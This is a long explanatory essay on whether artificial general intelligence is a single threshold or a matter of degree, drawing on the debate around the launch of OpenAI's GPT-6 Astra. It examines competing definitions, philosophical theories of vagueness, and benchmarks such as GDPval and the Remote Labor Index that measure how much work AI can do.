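# Is AGI a Single Threshold or a Matter of Degree?

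## What AGI means, and what it means to have it by degrees

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do the wide range of thinking work that people can do, though the exact definition is disputed. Many people treat AGI as a line that a system either has or has not crossed. Others think general ability comes in degrees, so a system can have much of it but not all.

Greg Brockman, president and co-founder of OpenAI, described AGI both as a matter of degree and as a threshold within a few months of 2026. In the spring he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that he was "basically 70 to 80% there", as the trade magazine R&D World reported, and that he expected AGI within a couple of years. On September 3, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, he told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there." OpenAI did not officially call the model AGI, as Android Authority noted in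 *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). At the same briefing Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to a report that Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. He added that AGI no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft and had become more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, which took place shortly before the launch, Brockman recalled that he and others at OpenAI had at first pictured a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI. It "hasn't played out like that at all", he said. He guessed that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". That spreads the crossing over three models and makes its date depend on who is judging.

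As reported, the spring percentage had no unit. It might have meant a share of tasks, a share of the research still to do, or nothing specific. The best clue to its meaning is computer use. In the spring, Brockman expected an AGI that would still have weak spots but could handle almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Astra's headline feature was operating ordinary software through the screen, as a person does. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Brockman saw this ability as a possible start of the "AGI era".

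Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was blunter, writing on the Monday after the launch that "AGI has arrived", as Information Age reported in *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*. Nvidia and OpenAI both gain from such announcements, since Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Huang had already made a similar announcement in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him about AGI, defined as a system able to start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang said that this was already possible, and pointed out that Fridman had not required the company to last. He had in mind an app that catches on for a few months and then fades. *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise* (Jacobs, 2026) also reports that he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia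 at zero. By Huang's own account, then, a system could meet Fridman's definition in March and still be nowhere near able to do Huang's job.

### Where the term came from

According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, Mark Gubrud was the first to use the term "artificial general intelligence", in a 1997 paper. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can be used in almost any operation that would otherwise need a human mind. In 2001 Shane Legg, a co-author of the DeepMind paper, came up with the same term independently. He suggested it to Ben Goertzel as the title of a book, which came out in 2007. The definition in that book requires a "reasonable degree" of self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to solve varied complex problems in varied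 contexts and to learn to solve problems that were unknown when the system was built.

Gubrud measured machines against people. The book's definition doesn't use humans as the standard, and its key phrase, "reasonable degree", can be met to a greater or lesser extent. Goertzel has kept to that view. "The human level is an arbitrary point," he told Musser for the September 2026 *Scientific American* article *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*.

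The definition of AGI that now gets the most attention comes from OpenAI's 2018 Charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, split this into two requirements. The system must be good at many kinds of work and do it without a person directing each step. "Most" seems to mean more than half, but the Charter doesn't specify whether to count occupations, hours or wages. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that economic value shifts with labour markets, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. She also asked "Which humans? Smarter at what?" about another OpenAI description of AGI, as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.

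OpenAI's own benchmark of economically valuable work, GDPval, bears on the Charter's wording, but the company left it out of the Astra launch materials, as TechRepublic observed in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026). We can't infer from the omission how Astra would have scored, but the launch offered no direct evidence on whether Astra meets the one definition of AGI that OpenAI had put in its founding principles.

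### Models, agents, benchmarks and jaggedness

A model is the program that developers produce through training, which adjusts the numbers in a very large network using text, images and other data until its outputs are useful. A large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, learns mainly by predicting the next word. An agent is a model inside software that lets it act in a loop. It reads the screen, clicks, types or runs code, checks the result, and repeats until it finishes or gives up. Engineers call this software, including its tools, memory and instructions, the harness.

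A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare one system with another. The score can depend heavily on the harness, the software around the model. In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, an agent has to work out the rules and the goal of an unfamiliar game-like world without instructions. Business Standard reported that the same model, Astra, scored 99.9% with a harness that kept its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions, which wipe that reasoning after every move. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, harness included, because that is what people use. They concede that, awkwardly, a model then becomes "more intelligent" when someone improves its harness, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator.

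AI ability is also jagged, meaning that it is very strong on some tasks and weak on others that people find no harder. Brockman said in the spring that the models of the time were superhuman at many tasks, including writing code, but still struggled with some very basic ones. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field, gave similar examples, such as older models that could not label the parts of an elephant. After the Astra launch, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales confidently predicted that someone would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

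Jaggedness is the main reason a single threshold for AGI is hard to set. If a person succeeds at advanced mathematics, we can usually assume they can count the chairs in a room. If AI also always learned easy things before hard ones, one well-chosen test might stand in for all the rest. But a jagged system that succeeds at a hard task may still fail at an easy one.

### Two kinds of definition

Under a binary definition, a system either is AGI or is not. The Charter's wording and Fridman's billion-dollar-company test are both binary. AGI then has an arrival date, at least in principle, and Brockman assumed there would be one when he mused on launch day about when people would later say "AGI was created."

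Under a graded definition, a system has AGI to some degree, on one scale or several. Burnell and colleagues, for example, divide human thinking into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition, and propose to score a system on each against a sample of people. The result is a profile of the system's strengths and weaknesses. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also leaned toward a graded view. Shortly before the launch, he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and said that his colleagues talk far more about a "continuous ramp" than about whether they have reached AGI.

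One scale may not be enough, because generality and skill can vary separately. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, pointed out to Musser that the first large language models were general but not very good. He and Peter Norvig had argued in 2023, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, that the most important parts of AGI had already arrived. Someone who cares mostly about generality can agree that AGI had arrived by then, while someone who also requires expert skill will date it later, even if they agree on every test result.

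### Share of tasks, share of the time, share of people

If someone describes a system as "80% of the way" to doing the work of an accounts office, they could mean any of three very different things. Suppose the office has ten kinds of job. The system might do eight of them perfectly and the other two not at all, so the office would keep staff for those two. It might do all ten but get each one wrong one time in five, so somebody would have to check everything. Or it might do all ten dependably and better than 80% of clerks, so that only the best clerks still beat it.

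A system's breadth is the share of tasks it can do to a stated standard. Brockman was talking about breadth when he said in the spring that new models had gone from doing about 20% of "your tasks" to about 80%.

Reliability is the share of the time that a system succeeds when it attempts the same task repeatedly. Burnell and colleagues warn that a system's results can vary wildly when it repeats a task, especially one with many steps. One success therefore shows that a system can do a task, but not that it will succeed again. Reliability also tends to depend on how long a task is, and the researcher Richard Ngo has proposed grading AGI by how long a task takes a person.

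"Share of people" can mean two things that are easy to confuse. One is the share of people a system outperforms. Burnell and colleagues would measure this against a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school, and they treat a system that beats half of that sample on every faculty differently from one that beats 99%. The choice of sample matters a lot, since beating most adults at contract law is much easier than beating most lawyers.

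The other reading is the share of people who can get the result for themselves, which could be very small even for a system that outperforms nearly everyone. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that on its first day Astra went only to selected organisations in an OpenAI access programme, with paying ChatGPT subscribers to follow within days, and that both versions blocked the most advanced cybersecurity work. Even people with access may not benefit much. Brockman told Stratechery that ChatGPT had a billion users, and that it was not clear they would feel the benefit of a more intelligent model if they used it as a replacement for a search engine.

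### Natural thresholds and cut-offs

A natural threshold is a point at which behaviour or effects change abruptly. Water freezes at 0 °C, for example, however people define ice. A cut-off is a line that people draw on a continuous scale because a decision needs one. Many countries set the voting age at 18 because lawmakers had to choose some age, although people's judgement doesn't suddenly change on that birthday.

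Much of the argument about AGI confuses natural thresholds with chosen cut-offs. When Goertzel calls the human level arbitrary, he is denying that it is a natural threshold where something special happens. That is no objection to a regulator or company using the human level as a convenient cut-off. Johnson argues that a high benchmark score cannot by itself establish that a system has entered "a fundamentally different category of intelligence". A pass mark is a cut-off, and passing it doesn't show that anything changed abruptly there.

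Some people claim to have found a natural threshold. Agüera y Arcas suggests that language is one, because a system that masters it gains an open-ended range of other abilities. In the spring, Brockman gave a more modest example, of an engineer at OpenAI who could not get the AI to do low-level systems work until a new version took a design document and built what he wanted. "It's almost slowly, slowly, slowly, all at once," Brockman said. One engineer's experience is weak evidence, and it has two possible explanations. The model's ability may have jumped between versions, or it may have risen steadily until handing over the job became easier than doing it, at which point the engineer suddenly changed his habits. Only the first would be a threshold in capability, though the second could matter just as much to an employer.

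Stronger models had followed Astra by December 2026, so its September results are a lower bound on what the best systems could do by then. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Astra could lay out a circuit board in engineering software and draft a tax return from a wage statement, and that it had helped to improve a mathematical result on the gaps between primes. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. It scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one that tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow.

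## Why definitions of AGI do not agree on one dividing line

Two people can accept all of Astra's test scores and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they mean different things by the term. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), describes AGI as "a family of related concepts" and lists eight, from doing most paid work to automating AI research. A system can even meet one definition but not another that sounds similar.

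### The settings that definitions leave open

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, collected six definitions of AGI for a 2026 essay arguing that the term has stopped being useful. One, from Google DeepMind, is AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Another, from the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, is stricter because it requires all the cognitive capabilities that humans have.

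Definitions of AGI differ in more than the number of tasks they require. A definition may count only paid work or all thinking. It may require a system to match people or to beat them, and it may or may not specify which people. Some definitions also require the system to learn new things, while others would accept one that had all its skills from the start.

The table below compares three definitions from OpenAI and Google DeepMind with two others. According to Sarma and colleagues, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 that an AGI should match a well-educated adult across ten areas of thinking. The ARC Prize foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the foundation's definition of AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

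| Definition | What counts | How much of it | Match or beat | Which people | New learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter | Economically valuable work | Most | Beat | Not stated | Not mentioned |
| Google DeepMind | Cognitive tasks | Most | Match | Not stated | Not mentioned |
| Hassabis | Cognitive capabilities | All | Match | Not stated | Implied, since people can learn |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten areas of thinking | All ten | Match | A well-educated adult | Partly, through memory |
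| ARC Prize | Skills | Any that a human can acquire | Match | Not stated | The core of the definition |

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published a week after the Astra launch, shows how much these settings matter. It compares Astra against tests that researchers have proposed since Turing. It also notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists.

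If human-like conversation is enough for AGI, then AGI arrived well before Astra. In Alan Turing's imitation game, a judge exchanges text with a person and a machine and must decide which is which. For this test, the society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models. Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego reports that judges in a March 2025 study took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real humans.

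AGI could also be defined by the ability to do a range of difficult things. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, drew up ten tasks and proposed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus thought that Astra might manage one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026). *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) presents the list as a way to make the "well-educated adult" standard concrete. But one task is to write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which hardly any well-educated adult could do. Another is to master a new video game within hours, which many teenagers can do. The list therefore compares systems with experts on some tasks and ordinary people on others, so a system's total depends on that mix as well as on its abilities.

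Astra does best when AGI is defined by learning. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public on its puzzle games and counted the actions they needed. With the harness that preserved its reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. That looks like learning a new skill as efficiently as a human, which is what ARC Prize's definition requires. ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI, partly because the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike the real world. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, on which Astra did much worse. Toby Walsh told Information Age that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test.

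Whether a definition of AGI says "most" or "all" can change whether a system meets it. By the society's figures, Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on the office tasks of Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. If "most" means more than half, Astra passes the first two and fails the third. If the requirement is nearly all, it fails all three. None of these benchmarks is a representative sample of paid work, so the scores can't settle whether Astra meets the Charter's definition.

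The society also asked what counts as the system, which most definitions do not specify. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to the company, a more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had then formalised and checked it. Someone who treats a company's models as one system can credit it with all of this work, while someone judging Astra alone can count only the formalisation and checking.

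Wording affects forecasts too. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor", a difference of 69 years. The RAND report describes high-level machine intelligence both as machines that outperform humans at every task and as machines that can carry out most professions as well as a typical person. If the first description is right, the gap is strange, because a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job. The wording of the questions probably explains some of the gap.

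### Useful from afar, misleading up close

Toner doesn't think the vagueness of "AGI" was always a problem. She compares the concept to a fuzzy cloud of related points. In the early 2000s, when every AI system did one narrow job such as filtering spam or reading zip codes, the whole cloud lay in roughly the same direction, so people could use the term and be understood, although they would have disagreed about exactly what it covered.

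Toner argues that the best AI systems now meet some people's definitions of AGI while falling well short of others'. If AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a preschooler to that of a PhD graduate, a system might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Because progress has been uneven, a system can meet some definitions well before others. Toner imagines three people who all say "AGI". One means an existing model with tools, another an AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third a machine that works exactly like a human brain. They may not notice that they are talking about different things. She advises people to stop using the word and name the specific milestone they mean.

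Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has compared the approach to AGI with driving from Chicago to the Bay Area. For most of the drive, nobody in the car needs to know where the Bay Area begins. Near the end, the passengers might start to argue about whether an outlying town is part of it. They argue more because they are closer, and their argument doesn't show that the Bay Area was an incoherent idea. Irving says the same of rising disagreement about the concept of AGI.

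Irving's point is compatible with most of Toner's. A coherent concept can still be too imprecise to be useful at close range, just as "the Bay Area" is too imprecise an address for a parcel. But the comparison works less well for the three people in Toner's example. Passengers who argue about whether an outlying town is in the Bay Area at least agree that San Francisco is, while people who disagree about AGI may not share a central example apart from humans. How useful the term will be depends on how many of the disputes are about borderline cases rather than central ones.

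### Heaps of sand and heaps of tasks

Philosophers have argued about blurred boundaries since ancient Greece, mostly through the paradox of the heap. A million grains of sand piled up make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap. But repeating that step enough times leads to the absurd conclusion that a single grain is a heap.

The same argument works for AGI. If a system that does 10,000 tasks that people do on computers, all as well as an expert, is AGI, it would be odd to deny the label to a system that can do one fewer. Repeating this step 9,999 times leads to the conclusion that a program that can do only one task is AGI. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to explain how the argument fails, and there are three well-known explanations.

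Timothy Williamson defends the view that a vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can know, so that some exact number of grains makes the smallest heap. On this view, "Astra is AGI" is already true or false, and AGI has an exact arrival date even if no research could find it. This preserves ordinary logic but gives little support to the idea of a natural threshold, because the boundary would come from how people use the word, and a system that crossed it need not suddenly behave differently. It's also hard to believe that usage has fixed a boundary for "AGI" when companies and their critics still disagree about what the word means.

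A second approach, which Kit Fine developed in the 1970s, considers every reasonable way of making a vague word precise. A sentence is true if it holds under all of them, false if it holds under none, and otherwise neither. "A pocket calculator is AGI" is false. "Astra is AGI" is neither true nor false, since Astra meets some reasonable definitions and not others. "Astra either is AGI or is not" is still true, because it holds under every definition. This approach fits Toner's cloud well. It also gives a practical rule, under which one would announce AGI only when a system meets the most demanding reasonable definition and deny it only while the system fails the least demanding. But it is hard to decide which definitions are reasonable. If Fridman's billion-dollar company definition counts, the range becomes very wide.

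The third approach treats truth as a matter of degree, from 0 to 1. In the heap argument, each step is almost perfectly true, say 0.9999, and the tiny shortfalls add up over 10,000 steps. "Astra is AGI" might then be 0.6 true. One problem is that in the standard version, if "Astra is AGI" is 0.5 true, then so is "Astra is AGI and Astra is not AGI", which looks like a contradiction. Another is that someone has to come up with the number. If one system learns faster and another does better work, giving each a single degree of truth means ranking them or calling them equal, even when we have no good reason to do either.

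A graded definition of AGI doesn't depend on this third theory. People can measure height in centimetres however philosophers explain the word "tall", and "over 180 cm" is simply true or false of a person. Similarly, someone can measure AI ability by degrees without taking a position on the nature of truth.

The tasks on a list of 10,000 differ from one another, unlike the grains in a heap of sand, and people disagree about which of them matter. Philosophers call this combinatory vagueness. A standard example is "religion", which has several typical features, such as gods, rituals and a moral code, but no agreed number or combination that is enough. "AGI" seems to be vague both about how many tasks a system must do and about which ones, and choosing a pass mark would settle only how many.

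### The case for allowing no exceptions

Some people think that all this makes a simple question look hard. One reader who replied to *AGI is Here*, a February 2026 essay, argued for a binary test. Under this test, an AI system is "unambiguously narrow" if there is any task that a typical human can do on a computer and the system can't.

There are good reasons for this strict reading. The term "AGI" arose as a contrast to narrow AI, which can do some things as well as a person but not others. If an AGI may also have exceptions, as the same reader pointed out, it is just a more useful narrow AI. Under the strict test, nobody has to decide how much each task matters, and a critic can refute a claim of AGI with one clear failure. The test also suits jagged systems, because a high average can hide a complete inability to do something basic.

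Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* (2026) is less strict, but it gives a reason for putting the line at the human level. Todd accepts that generality and capability are continuous and that any exact cut-off is arbitrary. But he argues that an AI with narrower abilities than a person remains a tool that makes people more productive, while one that can do almost everything a person can would be more like an addition to the workforce. If he is right, the human level is both a familiar point of comparison and roughly where AI's economic role changes.

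Todd judged that the leading models of early 2026 were still worse than almost all humans at some things. They struggled to manage projects that took more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom. They couldn't learn from experience for longer than about a week, and when they ran a vending machine, people could trick them. Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risk of AI takeover, had judged Claude Opus 4.5 similarly in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that January. She also mentioned the vending machine, and attributed such failures to weaknesses in learning on the job and long-term memory. She doubted that a better harness alone would fix them.

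These examples all describe models that came before Astra. Todd wrote, for instance, that the models of the time often failed at simple web navigation, but Astra's main selling point was its use of a computer. Some newer complaints have the same weakness. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg in September that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI", and described asking GPT-5.6, rather than Astra, to move his old playlists from iTunes to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours.

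Todd and Cotra also read OpenAI's definition more strictly than its word "most" requires. Todd takes it to mean that one would rather hire the AI for almost any job. Cotra treats it as similar to Wikipedia's definition, which covers virtually all cognitive tasks. Dean Ball thought Opus 4.5 basically met OpenAI's definition, and Cotra's dispute with him may have been partly about the model and partly about the word "most".

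The larger problem with the strict reading is that people fail it. The same reader suggested a more exact version, in which an AGI must do better than half of human participants on every task anyone can define. If there were only 20 tasks, and skill at each were independent of skill at the others, a randomly chosen person would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being in the better half on all 20. Real abilities are correlated to some extent, so the true odds are better, but across thousands of tasks practically nobody would pass.

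An easier version uses only tasks that nearly everyone can do. But if 95% of people can do each of 1,000 tasks, the average person still fails 50 of them. Someone defending this version could allow the machine 50 failures too. That seems fair, but then one failure no longer disqualifies the machine, and somebody has to choose the cut-off.

### The case that AGI has already arrived

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues make a similar objection to strict standards, arguing that no individual human can do every cognitive task, so we shouldn't require it of a machine. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* (2026), they accept that there is no "bright line" test and that any exact threshold is arbitrary. They think we can still recognise clear cases, as we do with humans and pocket calculators.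 They sort the evidence into three tiers: roughly the ability to hold an adequate conversation, expert performance in several fields, and revolutionary scientific discovery. They judged that the models of the time had reached the first two, which is already more than we require of a person to call them generally intelligent.

This is a strong reply to anyone who expects perfection, but it doesn't show that the models were clear cases of AGI. Because AI abilities are uneven, a few expert performances are weaker evidence of general ability in a model than in a person. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, 2026) makes a related objection, that people who claim AGI has arrived confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world.

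Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, noticed that Chen and colleagues changed one of their criteria during the argument. They begin with a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but later dismiss the requirement to control a body as biased toward humans. Story replied that their own definition had used humans as the standard. The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejected their starting point. He argued that a large enough look-up table could give all the right answers, and that nobody would call it intelligent. His objection applies to any definition based on task performance, including the strict one.

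*AGI is Here* itself made the more modest claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 were "minimum viable AGI", because they could reason, plan, pursue goals and "meaningfully attempt" most tasks that a human can. This standard is much easier to meet than one that requires success. *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* (2026), by the consultancy Forrester, set an even lower standard. It counts a system as "competent AGI", the first of its four stages, if it works effectively in one specific domain under close supervision. A system could meet that description without being general or autonomous, so it's hard to see what the label adds.

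The strict reading is too strict because if one failure rules out AGI, then no person has general intelligence. The standard in these announcements is too weak, since a system that attempts most tasks would count as AGI even if it failed at nearly all of them.

### AGI relative to a mix of tasks

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) tries to state the problem mathematically. He argues that "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning until someone specifies a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a way to score performance, and a budget of time, computing power and other resources. The distribution gives the share of each kind of task, which would be very different for an accounts office and a hospital.

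He then defines AGI by nine conditions. The first, breadth, requires that the agent score at least θ on a task drawn at random from the mix, with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the tolerated failure rate. Other conditions cover learning within a task, transfer from earlier tasks, robustness, autonomy and the use of tools. Some of them have odd results. For example, the tool condition requires an agent to do strictly better with tools than without, so an agent that did everything perfectly unaided would not be AGI.

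The central claim, that the same agent can be AGI for one mix of tasks and not for another, is plausible. A system that handles 99% of office tasks and 40% of nursing tasks will meet a 95% standard for office work but not for nursing. Majumdar's proof is less convincing. He compares a mix containing only a task the agent does well with one containing only a task it does badly, but a definition of *general* intelligence should arguably exclude one-task mixes. Good performance on one task also doesn't guarantee that the agent meets the other eight conditions.

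He also overstates how fragile the label is when he concludes that arbitrarily small changes in the task mix can remove it. Suppose the tolerated failure rate is 5% and the agent fails on 1% of the current mix. The agent would still meet the breadth condition unless more than 4% of the mix shifted from tasks it can do to tasks it can't. An arbitrarily small change is enough only if the agent is already at the tolerated failure rate. The proof of another theorem, on robustness, relies on 1 ≤ 1 − δ, which is false whenever δ, the tolerated failure rate, is above zero.

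One of the simpler results is that if an agent has to perform well on *every* possible mix of tasks, its guaranteed score is its score on its worst task, because one possible mix consists of that task alone. This is the strict reading again, where one failure disqualifies the agent. Majumdar also allows limiting the mixes to a reasonable set. An agent that passed on every mix in that set would deserve the label "AGI" without qualification, much as a sentence is true on Fine's approach when it holds on every reasonable way of making it precise.

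Majumdar's last argument uses Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. He infers that no procedure can reliably certify AGI, and that an AI can't certify itself. But an examiner only has to judge the system at hand, and can do so by sampling. If the system passes 300 tasks drawn at random from the chosen mix without a failure, the examiner can be about 95% confident that it fails on no more than 1% of that mix.

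Majumdar calls it a category error to predict when AGI will arrive without specifying the tasks and how to score them. That may be too harsh on people who have a rough mix of tasks in mind, such as the economically valuable work named in the Charter. Speed is also relative, but a driver can say when the car reached 100 km/h because everyone assumes it is measured relative to the road. Once someone has specified the mix of tasks, the pass mark, the tolerated failure rate and the budget, AGI's arrival can be dated to the day a system first meets those requirements.

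## The share of tasks AI can do

Brockman said in the spring that new models had gone from doing about 20% of "your tasks" to about 80%, but he didn't say whose tasks he was counting, how he divided work into tasks, or how well a model had to do a task for it to count. A programmer's tasks differ from a nurse's, and one programmer's week could be ten tasks or two hundred, depending on how finely someone divides it. Without those details, nobody can check the 80% or compare it with another company's figure, though he may have been describing a real change in how people around him worked.

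To measure breadth, researchers choose a list of tasks, set a standard for passing, test the system on each task and decide how much each task should count. The share is then a weighted average:

share = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here p is 1 if the system passes a task and 0 if it fails, and w is the task's weight. When all the weights are equal, the share is the number of passes divided by the number of tasks.

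How tasks are weighted can matter more than the test results. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks and AI can do eight of them, but those eight take up only 30% of the working hours. AI's share of the job is 80% by count and 30% by time. If the employer pays twice as much per hour for the other two tasks, because only senior staff can do them, AI's share of the wage bill is 30 ÷ (30 + 140), or about 18%. The share by count also depends on how finely the job is divided into tasks. Splitting one of the eight tasks into five would raise it to 12 out of 14, or 86%, while the shares by time and by wages would stay the same.

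People disagree about how to weight tasks. Many benchmarks take their tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, or choose fields by their share of the economy. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call this a mistake because much ordinary work can't justify the price of the best models. Their benchmark leaves out government and real estate and includes chip design and quantitative trading. That makes sense for someone who wants to know where the strongest models will be worth their price. But a high score on it would be weak evidence that AI can do "most economically valuable work", as OpenAI's Charter requires of AGI.

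### Comparing AI's work with a professional's

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) takes its tasks from well-paid office work across the American economy. It covers 44 mostly digital occupations with large total wages, chosen from the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP. Workers in these occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

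The published scores come from 220 of these tasks, five for each occupation regardless of its size. Experts from the same occupation compared the AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which, though Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The best model in the October 2025 paper, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), according to Brand and Burnham's (2026) review for the research group Epoch AI, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

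OpenAI has since built an internal successor, GDPval v2. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. Without a total score, we can't tell what share of the tasks either model did well.

The 74% is the share of comparisons with experts that the model won or tied, not the share of tasks it can do. A model that loses a comparison may still have produced something usable. The score also averages over several attempts at each task, so it reflects both how many tasks the model can do well and how reliably it does them. If two equally good professionals competed and tied 14% of the time, each would win 43% and score 57%, so 74% is well above parity with the experts.

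*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) sets a test closer to hiring someone. Its 240 projects include product animations, architectural drawings and musical arrangements, and freelancers had already done most of them for paying clients. The average project took a professional 28.9 hours and cost $633, though half took 11.5 hours or less. An AI agent gets the brief and the input files. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

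In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the projects, or 2.5%. Many of the failures were basic. About 18% of the AI deliverables had technical faults such as corrupt or empty files, and agents sometimes submitted videos that were far too short, such as 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes.

Scores then rose quickly. In mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about 99 of 240 projects, more than double the 17.9% it listed for Fable 5.1. The same page listed 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

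Some of the rise since 2025 probably comes from better harnesses. The first agents had an hour for each project, according to Brand and Burnham. By mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours and supplied more than 30 professional applications. It also added a second agent to criticise the work until that agent accepted it or the budget ran out. But a client would presumably want the AI to have enough time and the right software, so the later scores are the better guide to what AI can do.

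The index's results also change when projects are weighted by value. Among the first models tested, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed 2.1% of the projects, but Grok's were worth $858 and Sonnet's $1,280, both less than 1% of the $143,991 total. GPT-5 completed fewer projects than Grok, but they were worth more ($1,180), so the two measures rank the models differently. Each model completed only four or five projects, though, so a single project could change the order.

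### What people use AI for

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index test AI on tasks that researchers chose, while the Anthropic Economic Index records which occupational tasks people bring to Claude. Anthropic (2026) uses O*NET tasks to classify conversations in its consumer app and traffic through its API, which mostly comes from businesses.

In the first data, from January 2025, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 36% of jobs. The figure was 49% when Anthropic pooled all its data up to November 2025, according to a summary of the January 2026 report in *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026). Pooling may make the trend look steadier than it is, because a task stays on the list once someone has used Claude for it, so the total can't fall.

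Counting the tasks people use AI for can overstate or understate how many it can do. People try AI on tasks that it then fails, and they leave other tasks to humans out of habit or because a regulation requires it. Counting conversations adds the effect of who uses AI and how often. The Decoder reported that coding made up 35% of Claude use in February 2026, but that share is very little evidence of how many kinds of work Claude can do.

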